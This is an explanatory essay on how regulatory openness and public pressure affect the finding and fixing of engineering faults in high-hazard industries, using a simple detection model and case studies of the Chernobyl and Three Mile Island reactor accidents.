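# How regulatory transparency and public pressure affect the detection of engineering failures in high-hazard industries

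## How an engineering fault is found, and where openness enters

High-hazard industries, such as nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and mining, run systems that seldom fail badly but can kill many people when they do. Regulatory transparency means that companies in these industries share safety information with a government regulator, other companies with similar equipment, or the public. Finding a fault takes several steps, and openness can help one step while harming another. There is therefore some truth both in supporters' view that openness brings dangerous faults to light and in sceptics' view that publicity frightens people who know about faults into silence.

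High-hazard industries differ from others in that their accidents are rare but disastrous, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). For nuclear power, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) counted three to five accidents with core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), depending on whether the three wrecked reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three. The more pessimistic engineering estimates implied about one such accident over that period. But the paper warns that numbers this small support no broad conclusion, so such an industry cannot learn much by counting its disasters.

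A high-hazard industry has to learn from faults rather than accidents. An engineering fault is a weakness in design, construction, upkeep or operating procedures that could contribute to an accident. Many faults have no effect for years. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) calls a dormant fault an "accident pathogen" and gives the example of a failed emergency power system, which has no effect on a reactor until the main supply fails too. Many of the US reactor near misses in the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2012 report on nuclear safety came from problems that had existed for years, sometimes decades, and that the plants' own tests and inspections should have caught.

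A precursor event is an earlier, less harmful event that shows the same weakness as a later accident. Engineers call it a near miss when the event stops just short of the accident. Organisations set different thresholds for what counts as a precursor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) selects for closer study events that carried more than a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. The National Academy of Engineering points out that analysts can miss unanticipated dangers if the threshold is high and can be overwhelmed by false alarms if it is low. Precursors are plentiful. In health care, the Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) puts near misses at 7 to 100 times the number of harmful events.

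### The path from fault to correction

Someone first has to notice that something is wrong, which is hard in modern plants. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, argued that layers of backup equipment make a system hard to understand for the people who control it. The plant survives a single failure, so the failure is easy to overlook. People outside the responsible organisation sometimes see the danger first. The National Academy of Engineering cites disasters in which they had complained about the danger beforehand and been dismissed, including a landslide of mine waste that killed 144 people.

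Whoever notices must then report it. At the workshop behind the Academy's study, Christopher Hart of the US Federal Aviation Administration listed legal and political reasons for keeping quiet: the person who reports may take the blame, prosecutors may bring charges, the information may reach the public, and lawyers may use it in a civil suit. Publicity is only one item on that list, though it plausibly makes the others likelier. Duller obstacles matter as well. Phimister and colleagues (2003), whose *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, came across staff who had spotted events that managers would have wanted to hear about. The staff stayed silent because the events did not fit the official definition of a near miss. Managers usually cannot see the gap for themselves, which is the starting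 point of the mathematical model that Bakshi and Peura (2022) set out in *Prevent or Report?*

The next step is analysis, where the volume of reports is a problem. In the early 2000s the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential US scheme, received about 2,900 reports a month and had the staff to log only 15 to 20 percent of them. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) suggests ranking near misses by how bad the outcome could have been and exploring language models for sorting reports. Analysts can also misjudge a warning they have seen. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA had seen insulating foam come loose and strike the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. Because no strike had yet caused a disaster, engineers and managers came to treat the strikes as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already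 named this habit "the normalization of deviance".

The result must also reach everyone with the same problem. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach instruction near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported it, and the airline warned all its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake and hit the same mountain, killing everyone on board.

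Finally, someone has to act, which is far from automatic. *Designing System Reforms* (Goode, Read and colleagues, 2016) reports researchers' concerns that there is little evidence of organisations using incident data for prevention. Recent work on hospitals gives some reasons. *Closing investigations* (2025) describes how rigid deadlines in the English health system pushed staff to close inquiries rather than learn from them. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025), the most common complaint about how reports were handled was that they rarely led to concrete change. Hospitals differ from reactors, but the temptation to file a report and move on is not unique to medicine.

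Detection covers every step on this path until the warning reaches someone who can fix the fault. Correction is the fix itself, and it needs to be counted separately because a company can detect a fault and leave it in place.

### Openness to regulators, to other operators and to the public

People who find a fault can report it to the regulator, which can order a repair, or share it with other operators of the same equipment, who can learn from it. Sharing with other operators would have helped the TWA crew. Neither kind of openness requires telling the public, and both can be done through protected reporting, in which the recipient promises confidentiality or limited punishment. Public disclosure makes the information available to anyone, including the press, the industry's opponents and the courts.

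Public pressure consists of demands on operators or regulators from residents, campaigners, journalists, courts, customers or legislators. Disclosure and pressure can occur separately. A regulator may publish thousands of event reports that hardly anyone reads, and residents may campaign against a plant whose records they have never seen. The distinction matters when judging evidence, because a repair that follows a newspaper story may be due more to public anger than to the information in the story.

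How much openness to a regulator achieves depends partly on the regulator's independence. An independent regulator has its own expertise, money and legal powers, and is separate from those who promote or run the industry. Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents* concludes that the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all lacked an independent regulator when they licensed the reactors that later failed at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

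Formal separation does not rule out regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, made this charge against the NRC in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996). It cited a 1993 report by the agency's Inspector General, in which inspectors described efforts to dissuade them from finding violations. A campaign group's selection of evidence does not prove capture, but the example shows how capture could keep a fault from being pursued even after it comes within the regulator's reach.

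Inside the company, much depends on safety culture, the habits and priorities that decide whether people raise and act on safety problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency developed the idea in its analysis of Chernobyl. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, noted in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) that the NRC had long regarded culture as a matter for plant managers and was reluctant to include it in its oversight.

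### A simple model

Goode and colleagues describe learning from incidents as a series of steps in which no step can fail without affecting the end result. Multiplication captures this. Let n be the chance that someone notices a fault, r the chance that a person who has noticed it reports it, a the chance that someone analyses a reported fault properly and passes the result to those who can fix it, and c the chance that they then do so. The share of faults corrected is:

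n × r × a × c

The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the steps interact.

| | Little publicity | Publicity, modest fall in reporting | Publicity, steep fall in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed (n) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reported (r) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Analysed and passed on (a) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Corrected (c) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Faults corrected out of 100 | about 13 | about 21 | about 10 |

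With little publicity, staff notice 60 of 100 faults and report 48. Analysts deal properly with about 14 of those, and engineers fix about 13. Most faults make it through each step except analysis, but about 87 of the original 100 remain unfixed.

Now suppose publicity doubles the chance of proper analysis, because a regulator in the public eye hires more analysts, and slightly raises the chance of correction. If fear of exposure cuts the chance of reporting from 0.8 to 0.6, more faults are still corrected than without publicity. If it cuts the chance to 0.3, fewer are corrected, even though those that are reported are more likely to be properly analysed and fixed.

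With publicity, the share corrected is 0.6 × r × 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.342r. Without it, the share is 0.1296. The two shares are equal when r ≈ 0.38, so on these numbers publicity is worth having as long as it deters no more than about half of the reports.

Among other simplifications, the model treats all faults as equally dangerous, whereas fear may suppress the most damning reports first. It also allows only one route to correction. If publicity lets outsiders get 5 in every 100 faults repaired, independently of what happens inside the company, the total rises to about 15 even with reporting at 0.3. That is better than the 13 achieved with little publicity. Whether publicity helps is therefore an empirical question that depends on how far reporting falls and how much outsiders find for themselves.

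### Why incident counts mislead

Counting incidents before and after an industry opens up can't reliably settle those questions, because the number of reports equals the number of faults multiplied by the chance that someone notices and reports each one. A plant with 100 faults and a 0.5 chance of each being reported produces 50 reports. A plant with 80 faults and a 0.8 chance produces 64, so it looks more dangerous even though it has fewer faults.

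People make this mistake in practice. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) notes that government regulators in England have used incident reports to assess the safety of hospitals. *Know how to manage your near misses*, a Relias Media trade article, warns that staff are likely to stop disclosing near misses if senior managers or outside bodies read a high count as a sign of danger. The count then falls without any reduction in the danger.

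Inspectors' findings have the same weakness. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to build statistical models that allowed for missed violations. He could then study how detection rates varied among inspectors, instead of assuming that a plant with few recorded violations had few violations. In *Nuclear Power* (2013), GAO was still urging the NRC to analyse differences in oversight between its regions. A count is informative only with independent evidence of the chance of detection, such as data from automatic flight recorders, which log a dangerous manoeuvre whether or not the pilot reports it.

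### Perrow, the high-reliability school and Sagan

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable, however much care is taken, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A reactor has both properties. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds interactions of its own. *Learning from Normal Accidents* recounts that the book brought organisation theory to the forefront of safety research. If Perrow is right, the chance of noticing has an upper limit below 1, because some dangerous combinations become visible only when they happen.

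The high-reliability school began from the opposite observation, that the best organisations in some hazardous fields were nearly free of error (*Organizing for Reliability*). Its researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, where trial and error is a poor way to learn because the first error may be disastrous. The school's advice, which *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises, includes independent channels of communication, authority for the people closest to the danger, constant training, and learning from near misses. The free flow of information about risks inside the organisation is central to this advice. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

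Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against the safety record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near-accidents and sided largely with Perrow, but gave more weight to politics. He argued that accidents make learning valuable but also dangerous to careers and budgets. Officers who fear blame send up incomplete reports, leaders prefer explanations that clear the organisation, and secrecy keeps one unit from learning what happened to another. On this account, even a fully visible fault may go uncorrected because someone has an interest in obscuring it. Cooke is more hopeful in *Learning from Incidents* (2003), which presents a well-run system for learning from incidents as a bridge between Perrow and the high-reliability school.

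### What different kinds of evidence can show

Accident inquiries have access to records and witnesses, so they can trace who received a warning and where it stopped being passed on. But they start from disasters, so they seldom examine warnings that people heeded, and hindsight makes the warnings before a disaster look clearer than they were. Histories of faults exposed by outsiders show that outsiders can expose faults and how they do it, but not how often they fail to. Comparisons between open and closed political systems cover the largest differences in openness, but countries also differ in wealth and technology, and a secretive state may hide accidents, which the comparison then misses.

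Statistical studies and experiments are the best way to separate the effect of publicity from that of other changes at the same time. They need frequent events, so they usually examine minor violations or injuries rather than catastrophes. Records from reporting systems show what people will disclose under which promises, and sometimes which repairs followed. It is much harder to establish whether those repairs prevented accidents. The National Academy of Engineering believed that programmes for studying precursors often repay their cost, but knew of no comprehensive analysis that proved it. Woodier's doctoral thesis, which covered several safety-critical industries, found limited evidence that learning from near misses has improved safety.

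## Chernobyl: a known fault in a closed system

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, seconds after an operator pressed the button for an emergency shutdown. By August the Soviet government had reported 31 deaths and the evacuation of 135,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. Soviet engineers had already noticed and reported both of the design faults behind the explosion, but nobody had analysed them thoroughly, made sure that reactor crews understood them, or carried out the repairs.

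The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published two accounts of the accident by its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). INSAG-1, published in September 1986, relied on what Soviet experts had told the group. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, corrected it. INSAG-7 included a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had joined the nuclear regulator. Steinberg had some reason to defend his old colleagues, but he told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that a second Soviet report in the same volume, signed by managers of the institutes responsible for the reactor's design, reached essentially the same conclusions.

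### Two faults in one reactor

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which water runs through about 1,700 vertical channels in a block of graphite and boils as it cools the uranium fuel. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, while the water absorbs some of them. Reactivity is the balance between neutrons gained and lost. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

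The first fault was a positive void coefficient. Steam bubbles, or voids, absorb far fewer neutrons than the water they replace. When power rises, more water boils and more neutrons survive, so power rises further and boils more water. Most Western reactors use water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons, so losing the water stops the chain reaction.

The designers underestimated how much reactivity would rise as cooling water turned to steam. A small fraction of neutrons, written β, emerge some time after the atom splits, and this delay keeps a chain reaction slow enough to control. If reactivity exceeds β, the reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons. The designers calculated that if all the water turned to steam, reactivity would climb to 2β and then drop below zero, shutting the reactor down. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave about 5β and no shutdown. The problem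 was not apparent in a newly loaded core, which had a slightly negative void coefficient. The coefficient became strongly positive as the fuel aged and operators removed the extra absorbers that came with a new core.

The second fault was in the control rods. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a length of graphite called a displacer, which kept water out of the channel while the absorber was raised. When a rod was fully up, its displacer sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water both above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water, which had been absorbing neutrons, so reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before the absorber could bring it down. Engineers call this a positive scram, after the term for an emergency shutdown. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second, so the displacer took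 about three seconds to push out the lower column of water, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

The danger depended on how many rods were already partly inserted, because the absorbers in those rods began to work at once. Engineers expressed this as the operating reactivity margin, counted in equivalent rods. Studies after the accident found that with a margin of about 30 rods, a shutdown cut reactivity strongly in its first seconds. At 15, the minimum under the operating rules, it reduced reactivity by less than β in the first six seconds. At 7, it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds. The operators had no gauge for the margin, and a computer some 50 metres from their desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. They thought the margin mattered only for keeping power even across the core.

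On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed to a stop. The reactor had spent much of the previous day at half power, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. To keep the reaction going, the operators raised nearly all the rods, which left a margin equivalent to about 8 rods by later calculation. An operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40, and three seconds later alarms signalled that power was rising too fast. INSAG says nobody may ever know for certain what started the surge, but thinks the rods probably made the decisive contribution.

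### Where each warning stopped

The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK, released radioactivity. The official explanation was a badly made fuel channel. In 1976, however, a commission of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building traced the accident to the reactor's design. This secretive ministry ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme and had designed the RBMK. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but no RBMK received one until after the Chernobyl accident.

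From 1976 the ministries switched to more highly enriched fuel and added automatic controls to make the reactor steadier, but as the new fuel aged, the void effect again approached 5β. They also kept the real cause from the people in charge of running the plants. Shlyakhter and Wilson, in *Chernobyl* (1992), cite testimony by Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who directed the fatal test, that he knew of no earlier accidents at reactors of this type. Unlike United Airlines in 1974, the ministry had a way to reach every operator that needed the warning, but it gave them a more reassuring explanation instead.

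In September 1982 a fuel channel broke at Chernobyl's Unit 1 and threw fuel into the surrounding graphite. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government inquiry into the 1986 disaster, told the Communist Party's ruling committee, the Politburo (1986), that the energy ministry had investigated the earlier accident poorly and established neither its causes nor who was responsible. The chief engineer lost his post anyway. Shcherbina also counted 1,042 emergency shutdowns during the five-year plan that had just ended, 381 of them at RBMK plants. The ministry could have learned from these events, but its governing board had not discussed nuclear safety since 1983.

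The warning about the control rods got furthest. In November and December 1983, physicists measured the positive scram effect while starting up two new RBMK reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl Unit 4, which later exploded. Steinberg's commission found a February 1977 proposal for countering the effect, so the designers may have suspected it for years. The start-up teams suggested redesigning the rods and limiting how many the operators could fully withdraw. The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous and expected closer study to reveal other hazardous situations.

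The chief design institute then wrote to every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how far operators could raise the control rods. They would be allowed to fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods, and would have to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody added this restriction to the operating rules and, in INSAG's words, "apparently the matter was forgotten." Many people seem to have believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

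The restriction might not have prevented the accident anyway. Steinberg's commission calculated that it would have permitted a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, well below the existing minimum of 15. The institute had recognised the effect without calculating how bad it could be. The plant's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, generally sides with the staff but acknowledges that managers at all the RBMK plants knew about the test results. The designers, who could change the rods, had detected the fault, but the operators, who could have compensated by leaving more rods in the core, did not know about the results.

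The KGB, the Soviet security service, sent warnings by a separate route. The archival *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) includes its February 1979 warning to the Party's Central Committee about shortcomings in the plant's construction. In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (May 1983), Samoilov, a KGB officer in Moscow, called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the most dangerous plants in the country because their older units had no protective shell and no system for flooding the core in an emergency. This was a real weakness, but he did not mention the rods or the void coefficient, and he did not predict the accident. An IAEA engineer told the Los Angeles Times that a Western-style shell would probably have made "a huge difference" to the release of radioactivity, though Steinberg's commission thought the question needed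 more research.

According to LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026), KGB reports on construction flaws went to the Party, not to the responsible ministry or the specialists. If that is right, the warnings reached people who could give orders about the plants but not the people who could judge the warnings.

### The account given in Vienna

Some Soviet specialists identified the cause within days. At the start of May 1986, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute told his director, and later the country's leaders, that the rods and the large void coefficient were to blame, not the operators. Steinberg says the institute examined 13 possible scenarios in May and June and confirmed only this one. But at two meetings in June, a council under the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blamed the accident solely on staff errors.

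Shcherbina gave the Politburo a fuller account on 3 July. He put the operators' mistakes first, but also said that the void coefficient was twice as high as the design had projected, that the rods could make matters worse as they entered the core, and that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". He recommended building no more beyond those already under construction. Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, emphasises that the leadership therefore knew about the design faults by July. That is correct, but Shcherbina's ranking shows that the government did not invent the case against the operators for foreign audiences.

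From 25 to 29 August, the Soviet Union presented its findings to foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna. Valery Legasov, a chemist from the Kurchatov Institute, led the delegation. Its 382-page report attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. It also acknowledged the void effect and listed planned changes to the reactors, including longer control rods. It did not mention that the existing rods could add reactivity during a shutdown.

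INSAG wrote in 1992 that its members had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop others. They had little to test it against, because the plant data were sparse and partly inaccurate and the analysis came from a Soviet computer model adjusted to fit them. The group had no evidence on whether the operating rules suited the reactor, and it took at least one supposed rule from conversations with Soviet experts. It also published its report within weeks. According to a Soviet participant quoted by Shlyakhter and Wilson, the Soviet delegates had orders not to meet foreigners or answer their questions until Legasov got the policy relaxed. Reporters visiting the Soviet Union had no better access. Euromaidan Press' *Chornobyl nuclear disaster was tragedy in the making, declassified KGB files show* describes a report in which the KGB said that a Newsweek journalist visiting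 Kyiv in June 1986 had spoken only to its agents and sources.

Foreign experts also had a motive for accepting the story. Michael Long points out in his introduction to the interview with Steinberg that Western nuclear spokesmen were trying to convince a worried public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. Blaming reckless operators and a reactor design unlike Western ones suited that purpose. Legasov later told the Soviet Academy of Sciences, "I did not lie in Vienna; but I did not tell the whole truth." The remark is known only second-hand, from the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov.

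Even so, the delegation had released enough data for outsiders to find the gap in its account. The data included the position of the rods and the distribution of power in the core just before the explosion. When foreign analysts put these into their own models, some found that the void effect alone was too weak to reproduce the power surge the Soviet experts had described. They suggested the positive scram as another mechanism, and Soviet experts acknowledged this effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987.

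The regulator set up Steinberg's commission in February 1990, but the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give it the reactor's recorded data. A deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court instead let the investigators use the files from the criminal case, which were kept in a separate room because they were radioactive. INSAG used the commission's findings to re-examine the charges it had repeated in 1986.

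| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They broke a rule against running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | No such rule existed before the accident |
| They broke the rules by switching off the emergency core cooling | The rules allowed this with the chief engineer's approval, which they had, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Normal procedure required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
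| They disabled the shutdown for low water in the steam drums | They did not disable it |
| They ran the reactor with too small a margin of rods | They did, and this was more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

INSAG shifted the balance of blame towards the reactor's design and Soviet nuclear regulation, but it did not withdraw the rest of INSAG-1. It still considered the staff's critical actions "most ill judged", above all their decision to change the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power.

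Reviewers who depend on data from the organization they are reviewing can check whether its account is consistent, but they have trouble spotting what it omits. The measurements the Soviet Union released in Vienna were more useful than its narrative because other people could run their own calculations on them. The list of repairs was also informative. Steinberg's commission noticed that the changes to the reactors made little sense if the operators were the only problem. INSAG could have raised the same objection in 1986, when it already knew that the Soviet Union planned to lengthen the rods.

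### Did secrecy cause the accident?

Shlyakhter and Wilson call the accident an inevitable outcome of bad design, bad management and bad communication, and attribute much of this to Soviet secrecy. They mainly argue that when an organisation hides its accidents, others can learn only from their own. Dyatlov's ignorance of the earlier accidents supports this argument, as does the operators' ignorance of what the rod margin was for. If the crew had known that a low margin could make the shutdown button increase the reactor's power, they would have had a strong reason to stop the test.

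The designers knew about the rod fault, so secrecy does not explain why they left it uncorrected. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of noticing the fault was already high, but the chance of correcting it was close to zero. A lack of information cannot have been the only problem among Soviet leaders either. They could read about the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States as easily as anyone, and the IAEA's director general concluded that the Soviet Union had failed to act on its lessons.

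Production pressure explains more of the designers' inaction. Steinberg says that Soviet leaders wanted nuclear power to free oil and gas for export, but that their factories could not make enough of the heavy steel vessels that the rival reactor type needed. The planning documents for Chernobyl rated the RBMK the worst of three options on engineering and economic grounds, but the ministries chose it because its equipment was easier to obtain. The reactors also ran with fuel left in the core for longer, which saved money but raised the void coefficient. The designers avoided rapid full shutdowns in most emergencies because an RBMK plant supplied so much of the local grid's power. On 25 April 1986 the grid controller in Kiev asked the plant to postpone the test, which kept the reactor at half power for hours and helped create the conditions in which the operators lost control.

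Responsibility for safety was also divided. One ministry designed the reactor and another ran it, while separate institutes acted as scientific supervisor, reactor designer and plant designer. Chornobyl NPP argues that no single organisation was fully responsible for safety, whereas elsewhere an operating company would be. Consistent with this, the design institute announced the rod restriction, but the plants never adopted it.

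The regulator was in no position to make the designers address the fault. Until 1984 the nuclear safety committee was a division of the ministry that designed the RBMK. Soviet rules from 1974 required designers to list every departure from the rules and, if a rise in a reactor's power could cause a further rise, to prove explicitly that the reactor was safe. The designers of Chernobyl's second pair of reactors listed no departures, and the regulators approved their safety report in 1975. The regulators had relied on the designers' description of the design, which was much the same mistake INSAG made in 1986.

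Operator conduct mattered, but it may have affected when and where the accident happened more than whether it happened. Steinberg's commission described how an RBMK could have reached a similar state without anyone breaking a rule. If automatic controls cut a reactor from full power to the level needed to run the plant itself, the margin could fall below 15 rods within about an hour, and any shutdown after that might have set off the same surge. The commission also cited psychological studies that found Chernobyl's staff were much like those at other Soviet plants.

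The case is stronger evidence for sharing information with operators and an independent regulator than for public disclosure. Leaving more rods in the core required only a new instruction and someone to enforce it. The Soviet authorities announced the main safety measures within six weeks of the explosion, including doubling the minimum margin to 30 rods. The engineering knowledge behind these measures had existed for some time. Public pressure might have led to its use earlier, but so might protected reporting among the plants, with a regulator able to insist on a response.

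A simple contrast between Soviet secrecy and Western openness also leaves out too much. According to mashupmaster, in *Hidden Cold War History*, the historian Sonja Schmid takes apart several competing explanations in *Producing Power* (2015), including operator error, reactor design and the failings of the Soviet system as a whole. The record gives good reason to keep these explanations separate. Foreign experts who were free to question the Soviet account accepted much of it, while specialists inside the secretive ministry produced most of the research that overturned it. Steinberg credits them with this research, even though their managers had refused him the data.

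Secrecy, production pressure, divided responsibility and a weak regulator were all present at Chernobyl, so this one accident cannot show how much each contributed. It also cannot show what would have happened to the same warnings in a country with an independent regulator and a free press.

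## Three Mile Island and Fukushima: warnings missed in open societies

The United States in 1979 and Japan in 2011 both had a free press, an elected legislature and courts that heard lawsuits against nuclear companies. Both had a serious reactor accident that people inside the industry had warned of. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, engineers had described the weakness in writing, but nobody had the job of putting their reports together. At Fukushima Daiichi, the operator and the regulator knew that a large tsunami could cut the plant's power, but they left the plant unprotected against one and kept their discussions largely private.

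### A stuck valve and a misleading gauge

At Three Mile Island Unit 2, pumps drove water through the reactor core under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which held both water and steam, kept that pressure steady. A relief valve at the top of the tank opened if the pressure climbed too high.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a malfunction elsewhere in the Three Mile Island plant made the pressure in the reactor rise. A relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

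Emergency pumps started automatically and sent 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators had no direct measure of the water in the core, so they relied on the water level in the pressurizer, which misled them because the leak was at the top of that tank. As the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, raising its level while the core was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was above the water for long periods, and the metal casing failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods.

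The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, found that even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone. It expected the escaped radiation to cause no detectable illness, but estimated that the accident would cost a billion dollars or more.

The NRC's inspection office concluded that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. The Kemeny Commission focused more on why they had not. For more than two hours the operators did not realise that they were losing coolant, so they saw no reason to use those procedures, which were also inconsistent and misleading. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. No instrument showed directly that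 the cooling water was turning to steam.

### The warnings before Three Mile Island

Eighteen months earlier, much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977, a relief valve there stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The incident had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

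Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the incident, and a senior engineer at the company saw that the outcome had depended heavily on luck. He wrote in an internal memorandum that fuel damage would have been a real possibility if the reactor had been at full power. He strongly urged the company to give operators clear instructions about emergency cooling. He sent this warning 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, but the company issued no new instructions.

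In January 1978 an NRC official also pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, analysed how the pressurizer level could rise while the pressure fell, and questioned how operators would respond. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978 and took nine months to answer it. The NRC and its outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also had his analysis. Before the accident, neither the company nor the NRC alerted the utilities that ran Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

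Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, but the company neither informed its customers nor stressed these failures in its training courses. The valve at Three Mile Island Unit 2 had itself stuck open about a year before the accident. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, responded by installing the indicator light that later misled the operators. The control room previously had no such light, so this corrected part of the problem, but the light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

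The most persistent warning came from an NRC inspector, who in 1978 raised concerns about how operators at Davis-Besse had shut off emergency cooling. He made no progress for about five months. He then used the agency's "open-door policy" to go directly to two NRC commissioners, who thought the matter serious enough to pursue and met him one week before the accident.

These warnings were much better than the ones the KGB sent about Chernobyl, because they identified the mechanism and the mistake operators would make, and they went to engineers who could understand them. The remedy was a short instruction to operators not to cut back emergency cooling just because the pressurizer looked full. The Kemeny Commission described the general failing as a lack of "closure," meaning that people raised safety questions and sometimes studied them, but nobody made sure they were answered or that the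 answers reached the control rooms.

### Where the event reports stopped

American utilities had to send the NRC a Licensee Event Report after an important incident, so the agency held a lot of information about precursor events. According to the Kemeny Commission, the NRC had no systematic way of reviewing the reports and relied on individual staff members to remember earlier incidents and spot a pattern. In 1978 the General Accounting Office (GAO) criticised the NRC for failing to look for warning signs across plants, but the NRC had not acted on the criticism by the time of the accident.

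The agency also described incidents in ways that hid what mattered about them. An NRC publication covered the Davis-Besse incident under the heading "valve malfunction" and did not mention that the operators had interrupted the emergency cooling. Staff at another plant who read it might have checked their valves, but they would not have learned about the mistake they were likely to make if a valve stuck.

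The NRC's categories had a similar effect on inspections. The agency concentrated on equipment it classed as "safety-related". It excluded the relief valve because there was a backup valve behind it, and the backup valve because the relief valve was in front of it, so neither valve got the scrutiny that might have drawn attention to its poor record.

Even if the NRC had sent out a clear account of what happened at Davis-Besse in early 1978, it might not have reached the operators at Three Mile Island by March 1979. At the utility, technical analysts without a nuclear background screened reports of incidents at other plants, with no instructions on how to do so. They sometimes took several months to send summaries to designated colleagues. The person responsible in the training department often took several more months to look at them because of other work. The department held one two-hour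 class a year on experience at other plants.

The failures were in the reporting as well as in how the reports were read. The Kemeny Commission found repeated omissions and weak analysis in the event reports from Three Mile Island Unit 2. Utilities and manufacturers also had a financial reason to keep quiet about safety problems, which might bring stricter rules, and it was often unclear which of them would have to pay. Even so, enough information got through to reveal the danger.

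Some of the warnings before Three Mile Island were public. In 1974 the Reactor Safety Study, a large government-funded analysis of how reactors might fail, had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and could do as much damage. By the time of the accident, US plants had passed 400 reactor-years of operation, and by the study's figures an accident of that kind should have been expected. The NRC did not use the study systematically when it reviewed reactor designs. Publication made the information available to people who could act on it, but did not make any of them responsible for doing so.

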